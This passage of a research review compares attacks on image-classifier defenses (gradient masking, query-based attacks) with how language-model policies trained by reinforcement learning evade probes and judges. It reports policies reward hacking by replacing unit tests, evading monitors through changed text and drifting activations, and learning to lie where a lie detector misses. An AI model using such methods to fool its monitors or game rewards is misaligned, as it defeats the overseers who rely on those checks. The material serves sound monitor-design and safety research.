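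Reparameterization succeeded every time against an idealized Defense-GAN with a perfect search. The real Defense-GAN searches imperfectly, which shifted the images enough to make the attack fail. Athalye and colleagues then used backward-pass approximation, which succeeded on 45 percent of images. This was the partial break, leaving the defense with 55 percent accuracy on handwritten digits, the easiest of the data sets they used. They also used backward-pass approximation on PixelDefend, the other defense with vanishing gradients, so reparameterization didn't defeat any of the seven defenses as their developers had built them.

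The table gives accuracies under attack for four of the seven, before and after the new attacks. The data sets and budgets differ, so the rows can't be compared with each other. ImageNet is a much larger and harder collection of photographs than CIFAR-10.

| Defense | Images | Reported accuracy | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
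| Image transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The last row suggests that "completely" is a slight overstatement, though 9 percent is still too low for a working defense. The second row matters more. Adversarial training, which means training the network on adversarial examples, gave about 50 percent accuracy without the encoding and 30 percent with it. The encoding had weakened the attack used to generate the training examples, so the network never learned to resist a strong one.

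One of the seven was a detector, which made it the most similar to a monitor. It flagged images whose internal activations lay at unusual distances from those of their nearest neighbors. Its developers had tried to attack it by adding its score to their objective, but failed every time. Athalye and colleagues explain that the gradient reflected the distance to an image's current neighbors, which change as the image is modified. Without using the detector's gradient or score, Athalye and colleagues generated images that the classifier mislabeled with high confidence. The detector flagged 3 percent of these images (its recall) and 2 percent of ordinary images (its false-positive rate). Its developers told Athalye and colleagues that they had not intended it as a defense.

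### Adaptive attacks and the defenses of 2019 and 2020

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defense after that defense is finished. By 2020 nearly all papers on new defenses included one, and Tramèr and colleagues checked whether this had solved the problem. They chose 13 defenses from leading conferences and lowered the accuracy of every one, mostly with existing methods. The developers of 12 of the 13 confirmed that the attacks worked.

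One of the 13 defenses, k-Winners-Take-All, masked its gradients on purpose. It kept only the largest activations at each layer and set the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the image made the loss jump. Its developers reported 50 percent accuracy under attack when they combined it with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random changes to the image at each step of their attack, and accuracy fell to 0.16 percent. As with thermometer encoding, the masked network was less accurate under attack than a network with adversarial training alone.

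Other defenses masked their gradients by accident. One combined many small classifiers and had a reported accuracy of 57 percent. Its code contained an unnecessary logarithm that made the gradient numerically unstable. After Tramèr and colleagues removed the logarithm and improved the attack, accuracy fell below 5 percent. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) found that label smoothing, a common technique that trains a network toward slightly less certain answers, can also mask gradients and inflate estimates of robustness.

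Sometimes the original attack had stopped too early. A defense that used several deliberately different networks had a reported accuracy of 48 percent after attacks of ten steps. Larger steps cut this to 26 percent, and 250 steps cut it to 10 percent. Repeating the attack and then switching to another type reduced it to zero.

Two of the detectors among the 13 had very different results. One added noise to images and checked how the classifier's scores changed. Its developers reported that it caught 71 percent of adversarial images. Tramèr and colleagues altered images so that their scores matched those of ordinary images from another class, and the detector caught none. The other, a set of adversarially trained detectors, did better. In one arrangement its accuracy fell from 55 to 37 percent, and Tramèr and colleagues doubted they could push it much lower.

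They argue that nobody can automate this kind of testing. For any given attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it, so passing a fixed set of attacks proves little. AutoAttack, the best automated tool at the time, had been run on four of the same defenses. It succeeded only partly against two that the hand-designed attacks defeated completely.

### The defenses that held

Of the nine methods in the 2018 study, the two that didn't mask their gradients both used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues state its goal as a problem with two parts:

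minimize over the weights: the average of [ the maximum over allowed changes δ of L(x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is an attack, which searches for the change to image x that most raises the loss for its correct label y. The outer part adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. If the attack finds something close to the worst change, a low loss means that few harmful changes remain within the budget. Hiding the gradient helps lower this loss only if it also weakens the attack, so the quality of the attack matters a great deal.

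The resulting CIFAR-10 network labeled 87.3 percent of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.2 percent for the same type of network with ordinary training. After 20 steps of PGD, its accuracy fell to 45.8 percent. Athalye and colleagues later measured 47 percent and could not disprove the original claims. They warn that training against one kind of alteration gives only limited protection against others, and that the method was hard to scale to ImageNet.

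The claims made for the second method, a variant of adversarial training, held up partly because they were modest. Its developers had tested it with a strong attack and reported about 16 percent accuracy at half the usual perturbation limit, where the method of Mądry and colleagues scored over 70 percent.

Certified defenses offer a stronger guarantee, a proof that no alteration within a stated limit can change the classifier's answer for a given image. Better attacks within that limit therefore can't help. The proof covers only the kind and size of alteration it assumes. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) reports that the early certificates covered small alterations to handwritten digits, and that comparable guarantees for ImageNet seemed out of reach at the time.

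### Warning signs of masking

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a researcher suspect masking:

- A single gradient step finds more errors than many steps.
- An attack without access to the gradient finds more errors than one that uses it.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds errors where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget doesn't increase the attack's success.

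A properly working gradient attack shouldn't produce any of these five results. An attacker with the gradient can do everything that an attacker without it can do, so if the one without it does better, something is wrong with the gradient. This happened in the developers' own tests of thermometer encoding, where accuracy was 80 percent under their gradient attack but only 67 percent under adversarial examples transferred from another network. Against the network of Mądry and colleagues, the gradient attack did better, as it should. It left 45.8 percent accuracy, while examples transferred from a separately trained copy left 64.2 percent.

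Testing with an unlimited budget is a useful check because an attacker who can change every pixel by half the brightness range can turn any image into the same gray square. The defense with the unnecessary logarithm reported nearly 40 percent accuracy at that budget, which is impossible under a competent attack. Its developers saw accuracy fall as the budget grew and took this as evidence that the defense was not masking gradients.

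The signs are less useful for showing that a defense doesn't hide its gradients. Gomes compared many networks on CIFAR-10, and some of the results with a budget of 8 levels are below. The "scores only" attack estimates a direction from the classifier's outputs. AutoAttack combines several attacks and gives the best estimate here of the network's true robustness.

| Training method | One gradient step | Many gradient steps | Scores only | AutoAttack |
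|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 35% | 29.5% | 39% | 27.5% |
| Adversarial training with large single steps | 77% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Gradient clipping | 54% | 11.5% | 41% | 0% |
| Feature Scatter | 71.5% | 67.5% | 67% | 39% |

The first row shows what to expect from a network without masking. Feature Scatter, a published defense, barely shows the black-box sign, since 67 percent is almost the same as 67.5. An unlimited budget also reduced its accuracy to zero, as it should. Yet AutoAttack lowered its accuracy by more than 25 percentage points. The network with gradient clipping, which limits the size of weight updates during training, passes the black-box check if the comparison is with many gradient steps, but AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to zero. The gap between one gradient step and AutoAttack, a sign that Gomes added to the list, is large for both networks.

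False alarms also happen. Another network trained with PGD, at a larger budget, had 38 percent accuracy under many gradient steps and 36 percent under the scores-only attack. Gomes doesn't consider it masked, and a difference that small could easily be noise.

Some of these problems come from weak black-box attacks. The success of a transfer attack depends on how similar the defended model is to the model used to create the attack. Tramèr and colleagues observed in 2020 that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't disprove a claim of less than about 50 percent accuracy under attack. Attacks that query the defended model directly can do better, but Gomes notes that they are slow and sensitive to their settings. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that their list may not cover every case of masking.

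### How far the analogy reaches

Detaching a probe hinders a training run in roughly the way gradient masking hindered attackers. The training run can no longer compute a direction toward the probe's errors, but the errors are still there. The image classifier results are therefore strong evidence against the argument that a detector is safe because nobody can calculate a gradient through it, but much weaker evidence that a training run will find the errors.

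The attackers deliberately looked for errors by reading the defenses' code, plotting the loss, working out why an attack had stalled and writing a better one. A training run, by contrast, only reinforces high-scoring answers that the policy happens to write. If Tramèr and colleagues are right that automated attacks miss errors that people can find, a training run should miss some too.

Accuracy under attack is also a worst-case figure. The same network can label 93 percent of ordinary images correctly and none of the altered ones, because the attacker searches separately for a change to each image that makes the network mislabel it. A monitor's recall is instead an average over the hacks that the policy writes.

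Images are also easier to search than text. An attacker can change every pixel slightly and average the results of thousands of such changes. A policy writes whole words, and in Wong and colleagues' experiments it wrote only 16 answers to each problem at every step.

In other ways the training run has more freedom than the attackers had. They had to keep each image close to the original, whereas a policy can write any answer that earns the reward. Training also changes the activations that a probe reads. This representation drift had no equivalent in the image experiments, because the attackers couldn't change the classifier.

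In one case, training defeated a test without anyone intending it. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr and colleagues examined an ImageNet network that had trained on adversarial examples made with a single gradient step. The training succeeded by making the network's own gradient misleading, so that the single step produced harmless images, rather than by making the network robust. The network mislabeled 26.6 percent of images after a single-step attack on its own gradient, 36.3 percent when the images came from an attack on a different network, and 64.8 percent when the attacker took a small random step before using the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking.

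Making some of the training examples on other, fixed networks, whose gradients the training couldn't alter, reduced the problem. The worst error rate under a set of transfer attacks fell from 40.8 percent to about 34 percent. The case is a reason to doubt that a monitor is safe just because nobody is trying to evade it. But the training program could calculate how each change to the weights affected the loss on the altered images, and a detached monitor doesn't provide that information.

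## How many answers it takes to find a classifier's errors

An attacker who can't compute an image classifier's gradient can still submit images and see its answers. A search that uses only those answers is called a query-based attack, and its difficulty depends mainly on how many it needs. A training run also gets only answers from a detached monitor, so the image experiments give a first idea of how many it takes to find a classifier's errors. The number ranges from one answer per image to several million.

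### Estimating a gradient from scores

The simplest method is finite differences. The attacker raises one pixel value slightly, lowers it by the same amount and compares the two scores. If f is the loss, h is the size of the change and e_i is a change to the i-th value alone, the estimated slope is:

slope i ≈ [ f(x + h·e_i) − f(x − h·e_i) ] / 2h

Estimating a classifier's full gradient from its answers takes two queries for every value in the image. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) calculated in *ZOO* that this would take 536,406 queries for a standard ImageNet classifier, whose input has 268,203 values.

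Random-direction methods change all the values at once. The attacker draws a random direction v, measures the slope along it with two queries, and multiplies v by that slope. The gradient estimate is the average over n directions:

g = average of v · [ f(x + δv) − f(x − δv) ] / 2δ

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) sets each entry of v to +1 or −1 at random, while natural evolution strategies (NES) draws the entries from a normal distribution.

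Suppose an image has only two pixels, both at 0.5, and the loss near that point is three times the first pixel minus the second. The true gradient is (3, −1), but the attacker doesn't know this. With δ = 0.01, four queries give:

| Direction v | Loss at x + δv | Loss at x − δv | Slope | Slope × v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.02 | 0.98 | 2 | (2, 2) |
| (1, −1) | 1.04 | 0.96 | 4 | (4, −4) |

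The last column averages to (3, −1), the true gradient. A PGD step of size 0.05 then moves the pixels to 0.55 and 0.45, and the loss rises from 1.00 to 1.20. The estimate from the first direction alone, (2, 2), has the wrong sign for the second pixel, but a small step along it would still have raised the loss. As long as the loss is roughly linear, an estimate from one direction never points toward lower loss, because it reverses v when the slope along v is negative.

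Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, derive the NES estimate from the identity ∇π = π ∇log π, which also gives the text term of the policy gradient. π is a distribution over random images near the current one in their attack, and over answers in reinforcement learning. The two searches are therefore closely related, although it is hard to compare how many samples each needs.

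### The cost of dimension and noise

Two directions were enough in the example because an image with two pixels has only two dimensions. In a larger image, each direction mixes the slope at one pixel with random contributions from all the others. A standard measure of the estimate's quality is the cosine of its angle to the true gradient, which is 1 for a perfect estimate and 0 for a useless one. With n random directions and an image of D values, the cosine is roughly √(n/(n + D)). For 25 directions and 268,203 values, it is about 0.01, and raising it to 0.5 would take about 89,000 directions. The number of queries needed for a given quality is proportional to the number of values.

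Attacks can succeed with very poor slope estimates, because they only need to cause a wrong label and many slightly useful steps add up. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, measured how much additional queries help. On CIFAR-10, SPSA cut an undefended network's accuracy from 94.5 percent to below 5 percent after 2,048 queries. ImageNet took far more queries, which they attribute to the larger images. With up to 300 steps per attack, accuracy on ImageNet fell to 29 percent with 256 slope estimates per step, 2 percent with 2,048, and zero with 8,192. NES performed almost identically.

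Noise in the scores quickly increases the number of queries needed. If each score has an independent random error with standard deviation s, the error in a slope is s/(√2·δ). In the two-pixel example, an s of 0.01 gives an error of about 0.7, which is tolerable when the slopes are 2 and 4. An s of 0.1 gives an error of about 7, which is too large to measure them. Repeating each query 100 times and averaging reduces the error to 0.7 again, so ten times the noise requires a hundred times the queries. A larger δ also reduces the error, but the attacker then measures the slope over a longer distance, where the loss may curve.

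### Query counts on ImageNet

ZOO estimates slopes for 128 pixel values at a time and updates only those values, which takes fewer queries per step than estimating the full gradient. On ImageNet, it also searched for a coarse pattern of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged it to cover the image, which cut the number of values to search from 268,203 to 3,072. With a limit of 384,000 queries per image, it fooled the classifier on 88.9 percent of 150 images. An attack that used the real gradient succeeded every time, with changes about a third as large.

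A coarse pattern saves queries but can't represent every alteration. Chen, Zhang and colleagues picked a photograph of a bagel on which the coarse search had failed, and tried to make the classifier label it a grand piano. They succeeded after about 3.9 million queries by making the pattern finer in stages, and the attack failed without those stages.

Ilyas and colleagues also required the classifier to give a specific wrong label, which they chose at random for each image. Their NES attack used 50 queries per step and succeeded on 99.2 percent of 1,000 images, with a median of 11,550 queries, or about 230 steps. A version of the attack worked on Google's commercial Cloud Vision service, which labeled an altered picture of skiers "dog".

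The most query-efficient of these attacks doesn't estimate a gradient. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) starts by adding random vertical stripes to the image. At each step it picks a random square, shifts its colors by the maximum allowed amount, and keeps the change if the classifier's score moves closer to an error. Against three ImageNet classifiers, with a limit of 10,000 queries, it failed on at most 0.3 percent of images and needed 197, 73 and 31 queries on average. On the third classifier the median was one query, so the stripes alone usually caused an error.

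Much of this efficiency comes from knowing what kind of change causes image networks to make errors. When Andriushchenko and colleagues changed scattered pixels independently instead of whole squares, the average number of queries needed on the second classifier rose from 73 to 401.

Some attacks need only the classifier's label. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced one, the Boundary Attack, in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. It starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, such as random noise, then takes small random steps toward the original photograph and keeps only those that leave the label wrong. On an ImageNet classifier it took about 1.2 million queries to settle on a final image, whereas a strong gradient attack took 16,000 forward passes and 16,000 backward passes. The Boundary Attack's final changes to the photograph were about as small as those of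 the gradient attacks. An attacker who only wants a change too small to see can stop much sooner.

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses the failed steps that the Boundary Attack throws away. It finds a point where the label is about to change, then tries a batch of small random changes to that point, with about 100 in the first batch. Each change gets a value of +1 if the label comes out wrong and −1 if it comes out right. Multiplying each change by its value and averaging the results gives a direction, as in the formula for g but with one-bit answers. On CIFAR-10, after 1,000 queries, about 70 percent of attacks had succeeded within the usual budget of 8 brightness levels. The Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to match that.

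The table compares the attacks on ImageNet. The networks, sizes of alteration and stopping rules differ, so only large gaps mean much.

| Attack | Answer from the classifier | Goal | Success | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | All scores | Any wrong label | 88.9% | Up to 384,000 |
| NES | All scores | A chosen wrong label | 99.2% | 11,550 (median) |
| NES | Top label and its score | A chosen wrong label | 93.6% | 49,624 (median) |
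| NES | Top label only | A chosen wrong label | 90% | 2.7 million (median) |
| Square Attack | All scores | Any wrong label | 99.7–100% | 31–197 (average) |
| Boundary Attack | Top label only | Smallest alteration | Starts from an error | 1.2 million (average) |
| HopSkipJump | Top label only | Any wrong label within 16 levels | About 50% | 1,000 |

### Testing defenses that mask their gradients

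Query-based attacks are a good test for gradient masking because they compare scores at points some distance apart. Uesato and colleagues used one such attack, SPSA, on a defense that compressed each image as a JPEG before classifying it, a step with no usable gradient. SPSA reduced accuracy on ImageNet to zero, from 15 percent under a transfer attack. It also reduced the accuracy of another defense, PixelDefend, from 75 percent to 10 percent on CIFAR-10, close to the 9 percent that Athalye and colleagues reached with an approximate gradient.

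An adversarially trained network, by contrast, kept 47 percent accuracy under a gradient attack and 51 percent under SPSA. SPSA succeeded and the gradient attack failed on only 0.2 percent of images. This makes it less likely that the training had merely made the network's errors harder to find.

Later researchers have used query-based attacks in the same way. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that several training methods giving extra weight to important images tended not to improve accuracy under SPSA, a sign that they were only masking gradients. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested a handwritten-digit classifier trained against a different kind of alteration. Its accuracy was 69 percent after one PGD attempt, 36 percent after 100 PGD attempts from random starting points, and 2.4 percent after a single run of Square Attack.

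### What makes the search more expensive

**Coarser answers.** When Ilyas and colleagues could see only the top label and its score, the median number of queries they needed rose about fourfold. With the label alone it rose more than 200-fold, but 90 percent of attacks still succeeded. To replace the missing score, they made 50 small random changes to an image and counted how often the target label came up. HopSkipJump later made label-only attacks with far fewer queries, and *ADBA* (2024) reports a further improvement over four leading label-only attacks on six ImageNet classifiers. Returning only labels therefore slowed attackers considerably, but better methods have since eliminated much of the increase in queries.

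Brendel and colleagues argue that random elements in a classifier can severely impede attempts to estimate its gradient from scores. However, the randomness doesn't remove the classifier's errors. Uesato and colleagues and Athalye and colleagues both defeated random resizing and padding, but they did so by averaging real gradients, so neither result shows how many queries an attacker with only scores would have needed. Andriushchenko and colleagues mention an earlier genetic algorithm that used only scores and also lowered the accuracy of randomized defenses.

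Random errors can be harmless if the underlying judgment is correct. Wong and colleagues simulated imperfect monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels for reward hacking. Simulated monitors with 70 and 90 percent accuracy limited hacking at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training. Averaging away the random flips would leave only the true labels, so the policy had no pattern of errors to learn. Adding noise to a real monitor doesn't give the same protection, because averaging away the noise would leave the monitor's own consistent errors. These 2026 results also support the general rule of testing language-model defenses against attacks or training that can adapt to them.

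**Query limits and prices.** In 2019 Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, the median NES attack takes about six minutes with full scores and 25 hours with labels only. Ilyas and colleagues report that another commercial classifier costs at least $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500, so the first attack would cost about $22 and the second about $6,500. Such rate limits and prices discourage inefficient attacks, but a cap on total queries would have to be very low to stop Square Attack.

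A slow classifier has a similar effect. PixelDefend was so slow that Uesato and colleagues tested it on only 100 images. They acknowledge that a search using more computation might have found more errors.

**Detection of repeated queries.** Most of these attacks submit many nearly identical images. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright suggest that a service could treat a burst of similar queries as fraud, which would filter out the less efficient attacks. They didn't test whether this would stop an attacker or only slow one down. The idea would do little to protect a monitor during training, because the program deliberately asks for 16 answers to the same problem and needs a verdict on each.

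### Why training verdicts are different from attack queries

A run like those of Wong and colleagues, with 256 answers at each of 400 steps, receives 102,400 verdicts from its monitor. That is about nine times the median number of queries for the NES attack with full scores, and about 1/26 of the median for its label-only version. Neither ratio predicts whether a policy will learn to evade its monitor.

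An attack uses all its queries on one image and starts again with the next. Training changes weights that affect the answers to every problem, so a hack that the policy learns on one problem can spread to others. The training program can calculate exactly how each weight affects the probability of each answer, and has to learn only the rewards by trial. It doesn't need to estimate a gradient by nudging the weights in random directions, which would be almost useless with 256 directions and Qwen3-4B's roughly 4 billion weights. The formula relating the number of queries to dimension therefore doesn't carry over to training.

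The policy update also receives only a total that combines the classifier's verdict with the test results, whereas an attacker sees the verdict by itself. In the coding task, for example, a flagged hack can earn the same total as an honest answer that compiles but fails the tests. Verdicts on honest answers don't directly show which hacks the monitor misses. And if all 16 answers to a problem earn the same total, none is above average, so those rewards give the update no direction. The number of useful verdicts may therefore be far below 102,400. But the update doesn't need information about why a missed hack scored well to make it more common.

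The greatest difference is still that evasion must first occur by chance. If 1 in 100 of the policy's answers is a hack that the monitor misses, one will almost certainly appear within a few steps. If the rate is one in a million and stays there, the chance that one appears during the run is only about 10 percent. Training can make related answers more common, which may make a rare form of evasion likely enough to appear.

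Returning only a yes-or-no flag probably protects a monitor in training less than it protects an image classifier from attack. The policy update averages over many sampled answers, so a style that the monitor flags 60 percent of the time does better than one flagged 90 percent of the time, other things being equal. Ilyas and colleagues needed 50 extra queries to get a graded score like this from labels, while a training run gets one from its ordinary sampling.

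A developer planning a training run can learn more from how often the untrained policy writes hacks that the monitor misses than from any query count from image attacks. The developer can estimate this rate by labeling a sample of answers before training. If 3,000 labeled answers contain no missed hack, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. But a rate just under that limit would still produce about 100 missed hacks among 102,400 answers, even if training never made them more common.

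## Deciding whether to put the monitor in the reward

A developer who knows how often a policy writes hacks that the monitor misses still has to decide what the monitor's verdicts should do during training. The verdicts can lower the reward, remove answers from training, or have no effect. The best evidence on this choice comes from Wong and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-4B with probes and judges on three tasks. They ran each arrangement ten times with different random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the problems.

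The main task was the coding task with the run_tests flaw. In the second task, the policy answered patients' medical questions. It earned 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer and half a point for a wrong answer that agreed with a wrong diagnosis the patient had suggested. The policy learned to agree with patients, even though correct answers scored higher. The third was the biography task, where the reward weighted detail twice as heavily as accuracy.

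In the simplest arrangement for the coding task, a flagged answer lost the 3 points for passing the tests, but most runs still learned to hack. Policies trained with the judge solved slightly more problems than the original model, and those trained with the probe solved slightly fewer. Both did much worse than policies trained on a version of the task without the flaw.

### Two ways to get past a probe

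Wong and colleagues distinguish two kinds of evasion. In semantic evasion, the policy writes hacks that the probe would have missed even before training. In representation evasion, drift in the representations lowers the probe's scores. A judge reads only text, so only semantic evasion works against it.

A developer can separate changes in the text from representation drift by running the original model on the trained policy's answers. Suppose hacks typically scored 0.7 before training, and the probe flags anything above 0.48, the threshold in the coding runs. After training, a new hack scores 0.15, but the same text scores 0.4 when the original model processes it. The fall from 0.7 to 0.4 comes from the text, and the remaining change of −0.25 is representation drift.

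In every run with a probe penalty, drift came after semantic evasion. The drift averaged −0.24 (95 percent confidence interval −0.37 to −0.12). Someone who tested only the finished policy would see both the drift and the evasion but not their order, and could easily conclude that the shifted activations had let the hacking start.

Wong and colleagues report drift under a reward penalty alone, and they present this as contrary to *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of coding models and deception probes. They cite that study for evasion under a direct loss penalty. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's detached monitor held up better, but their model, probe and training were different, and it isn't clear which difference matters.

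The drift was fairly local. Wong and colleagues trained probes at five of the model's 36 layers, all on the same data, but used only the one at layer 22 for the penalty. Scores also fell at layer 18, but didn't change at layer 9 and rose slightly at layers 27 and 35. A spare probe at another layer might therefore keep working despite the drift, although it would still have to detect the new kinds of hack.

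A probe can also lose recall in a run that never hacks. Wong and colleagues trained another probe on hacks from three unmonitored runs, then used it as a penalty. It suppressed hacking when they repeated those three runs and in seven runs with new seeds. The probe didn't drift in the repeated runs, but its drift averaged −0.32 in the new ones, at least as much as the original probe's.

One further run shows how this can happen. The original probe, at a loose threshold, flagged about 60 percent of the policy's answers at the start, all of them false alarms because the policy wasn't hacking. By step 400, the probe's recall on a stored set of hacks had fallen from 89 to 48 percent. This loss was easy to miss, because the alarms had nearly stopped and the policy still wasn't hacking. A penalty on honest answers rewards the policy for shifting its activations, even when it isn't hacking.

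### Penalties and screening

Wong and colleagues compared screening with two kinds of penalty. A threshold penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for every flagged answer. A proportional penalty subtracts more as the monitor's score rises, so even unflagged answers lose some reward.

The table applies all three to four made-up answers, with a threshold of 0.48 and a maximum penalty of 3 points.

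| Answer | Probe score | Threshold penalty | Proportional penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 0.1 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Honest but wrong | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Hack, not flagged | 0.3 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Hack, flagged | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.1 | Dropped |

Only the proportional penalty gives the correct answer a higher reward than the unflagged hack. But it also rewards every reduction in the probe's score, on honest answers as well as hacks, so it gives the policy much more information about the probe.

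To compare many arrangements, Wong and colleagues divided the size of the monitor's penalty by the rest of the reward and averaged this ratio over the first 20 steps, before hacking began. For example, if answers earn about 1.1 points from the tests and the monitor's penalty averages 0.3, the ratio is about 0.27. They varied the ratio by switching between the three methods, setting the penalty to 0.5, 1 or 2 times the reward for passing, and moving the threshold.

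Stronger monitoring was correlated with fewer hacked runs (−0.65) and, weakly, with more drift (−0.24). The second correlation is negative because drift values are negative, and it accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in drift. The judges' penalties covered too narrow a range for a similar analysis.

These results don't favor using a small penalty or a monitor that rarely fires. In either case, the policy hacked and incurred the occasional penalty, without having to evade the monitor.

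The strongest setting, a proportional penalty at double weight, failed differently. In 40 percent of runs the policy degenerated, meaning that it stopped solving problems and wrote worthless answers that the probe scored near zero. The maximum penalty is 6 points, so an honest but wrong answer with a probe score of 0.4 gets 0.5 − 2.4, or −1.9. A worthless answer that compiles and has a probe score of 0.03 gets about 0.3. If none of the 16 answers to a hard problem is correct, the worthless one can easily have the highest total, and the update then makes such answers more common. Wong and colleagues count this as evasion, partly because drift in the probe runs that degenerated averaged −0.62. Degeneration was rare overall, with 12 cases in 670 runs, two of them caused by a different reward for passing tests.

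Screening eliminated drift in the probe runs, probably because a dropped answer produces no update and so puts no pressure on the activations that produced it. But the policy still learned to write hacks that the probe missed. Screening brought no benefit with judges.

Screening can fail even with perfect labels. When Wong and colleagues dropped every true hack from training, four of ten runs still learned to hack. They counted an answer as a hack only if the policy replaced the tests, passed its own version and failed the real one. An answer that replaced the tests but also solved the problem therefore stayed in training and earned full reward. These answers reinforced replacing the tests, and screening never penalized it. A looser threshold that also catches these near-hacks should help, but it discards more legitimate answers.

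### When honest work pays better

A monitor's errors affect the policy by changing the average reward for each kind of answer. Wong and colleagues estimate these averages for their simulated monitor with 90 percent accuracy.

If the monitor catches 90 percent of hacks and each flagged attempt loses 3 points, a successful hack averages 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points. An honest attempt gets 0.5 for compiling and, at the 35 percent solve rate when hacking takes off, an average of 0.35 × 3 = 1.05 more. False alarms on 10 percent of honest attempts reduce that total by 0.3 to 1.25, which is still higher than the average for a hack.

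The same arithmetic works for other monitors. For the real monitors, the table uses the recall and false-positive rates that Wong and colleagues measured on stored examples.

| Monitor | Hacks flagged | Honest answers flagged | Average for a hack | Average for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
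| Judge | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

The judge did no better than the simulated monitor with 70 percent accuracy. By these figures it should have done far better, because under the judge hacking and honest work earn almost the same reward. The judge probably fell short because its errors, unlike random ones, follow a pattern that the policy can learn. If the policy learns to write hacks that the judge catches only 25 percent of the time, the average hack earns 2.75 points, which is more than honest work earns.

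The arithmetic also helps explain why easier problems reduce hacking. On the easiest set, the policy could solve 49 percent of the problems at the start. At that rate, an honest attempt under the judge earns an average reward of about 1.87, compared with 1.48 for a hack. Hacking began about 70 steps later on that set than on the standard one. Doubling the length of the unmonitored runs hardly changed the final hacking rates, so the easier problems reduced hacking as well as delaying it.

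Accuracy on stored examples didn't predict which judges would hold up during training. Qwen3 235B, the main judge, and GLM 5.1 had almost identical accuracy (86 and 85 percent) and recall (both 67 percent). But policies trained with GLM as the judge solved 19.4 percent of the test problems, compared with 12.7 percent for those trained with Qwen. In general, judges with higher scores on an index of overall capability lost less accuracy during training. Letting the judge reason first helped Qwen but hurt GLM.

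Keeping a monitor out of the reward doesn't protect it if a similar monitor is in the reward. In three runs where the accuracy of the Qwen judge used in training fell by 43 points, Wong and colleagues showed the same answers to three judges that had played no part in the training. The accuracy of those judges fell by 34, 33 and 30 points. With only three runs the margins of error are wide, and all four judges used the same prompt, so more varied monitors might do better.

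Probe design also matters. *RL-Obfuscation* (Gupta and Jenner, 2025) used reinforcement learning to reward models for evading probes, and found that some probe designs failed while others kept working.

Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to the other two tasks. They loosened the monitors' thresholds, added easier problems, and used a stronger judge or, for probes, screening. On the medical task, where the original probe penalty had made no difference, the new version cut the rate of agreeing with wrong diagnoses by 22 points, to about the level of training without the loophole, and lowered accuracy by about one point. This probe had flagged nearly half of the honest answers in the stored examples, so screening with it probably discarded many good answers. On the biography task, an improved judge cut padding with invented facts by 86 points, nearly eliminating it, while an improved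 probe cut it by only 9.

### Lie detectors that only label data

A monitor can also enter the reward through the people who label training data. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied what happens when labelers have a lie detector. They point out that even an alarm on a labeler's screen puts the detector in the reward.

The researchers built a set of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful answer and one that contradicts information in the prompt. They used a small part of the set to train a probe on a language model's activations. For the rest, a simulated labeler chose between the two answers, valuing the truth at 1, a lie the probe missed at 2, and a lie the probe detected at −1. The labeler therefore preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73 percent of the time, but rarely preferred a detected one. The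 probe was not used in training after the labeling.

Cundy and Gleave then trained policies on these labels using GRPO and direct preference optimization (DPO). In GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that Wong and colleagues also used, the policy writes its own answers and a reward model trained on the labels scores them. In DPO, the policy learns from the fixed pairs of answers without generating its own.

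How often the policies lied depended heavily on the training method and the probe's recall. When recall was below about 70 percent, GRPO policies lied in more than 85 percent of their answers, and the probe missed nearly all of these lies. At 95 percent recall, one GRPO policy lied in 8 percent of its answers. DPO policies lied in less than 25 percent of their answers at realistic levels of recall.

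The GRPO policies must have learned which lies the probe would miss. If recall is p, a lie chosen at random is worth on average:

2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p

A random lie is worth less than the truth, which is worth 1, whenever recall is above one third. At 57 percent recall it is worth about 0.3, so a policy that couldn't tell which lies were safe should have been honest. But the policy Cundy and Gleave trained at that recall lied in 93 percent of its answers.

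No gradient passed through the probe, and the probe never scored an answer the policy wrote during training. The policy learned about the probe's errors only through a reward model trained on labels that the probe had influenced. When Cundy and Gleave used a more powerful reward model with access to the true values, the policies generally lied more.

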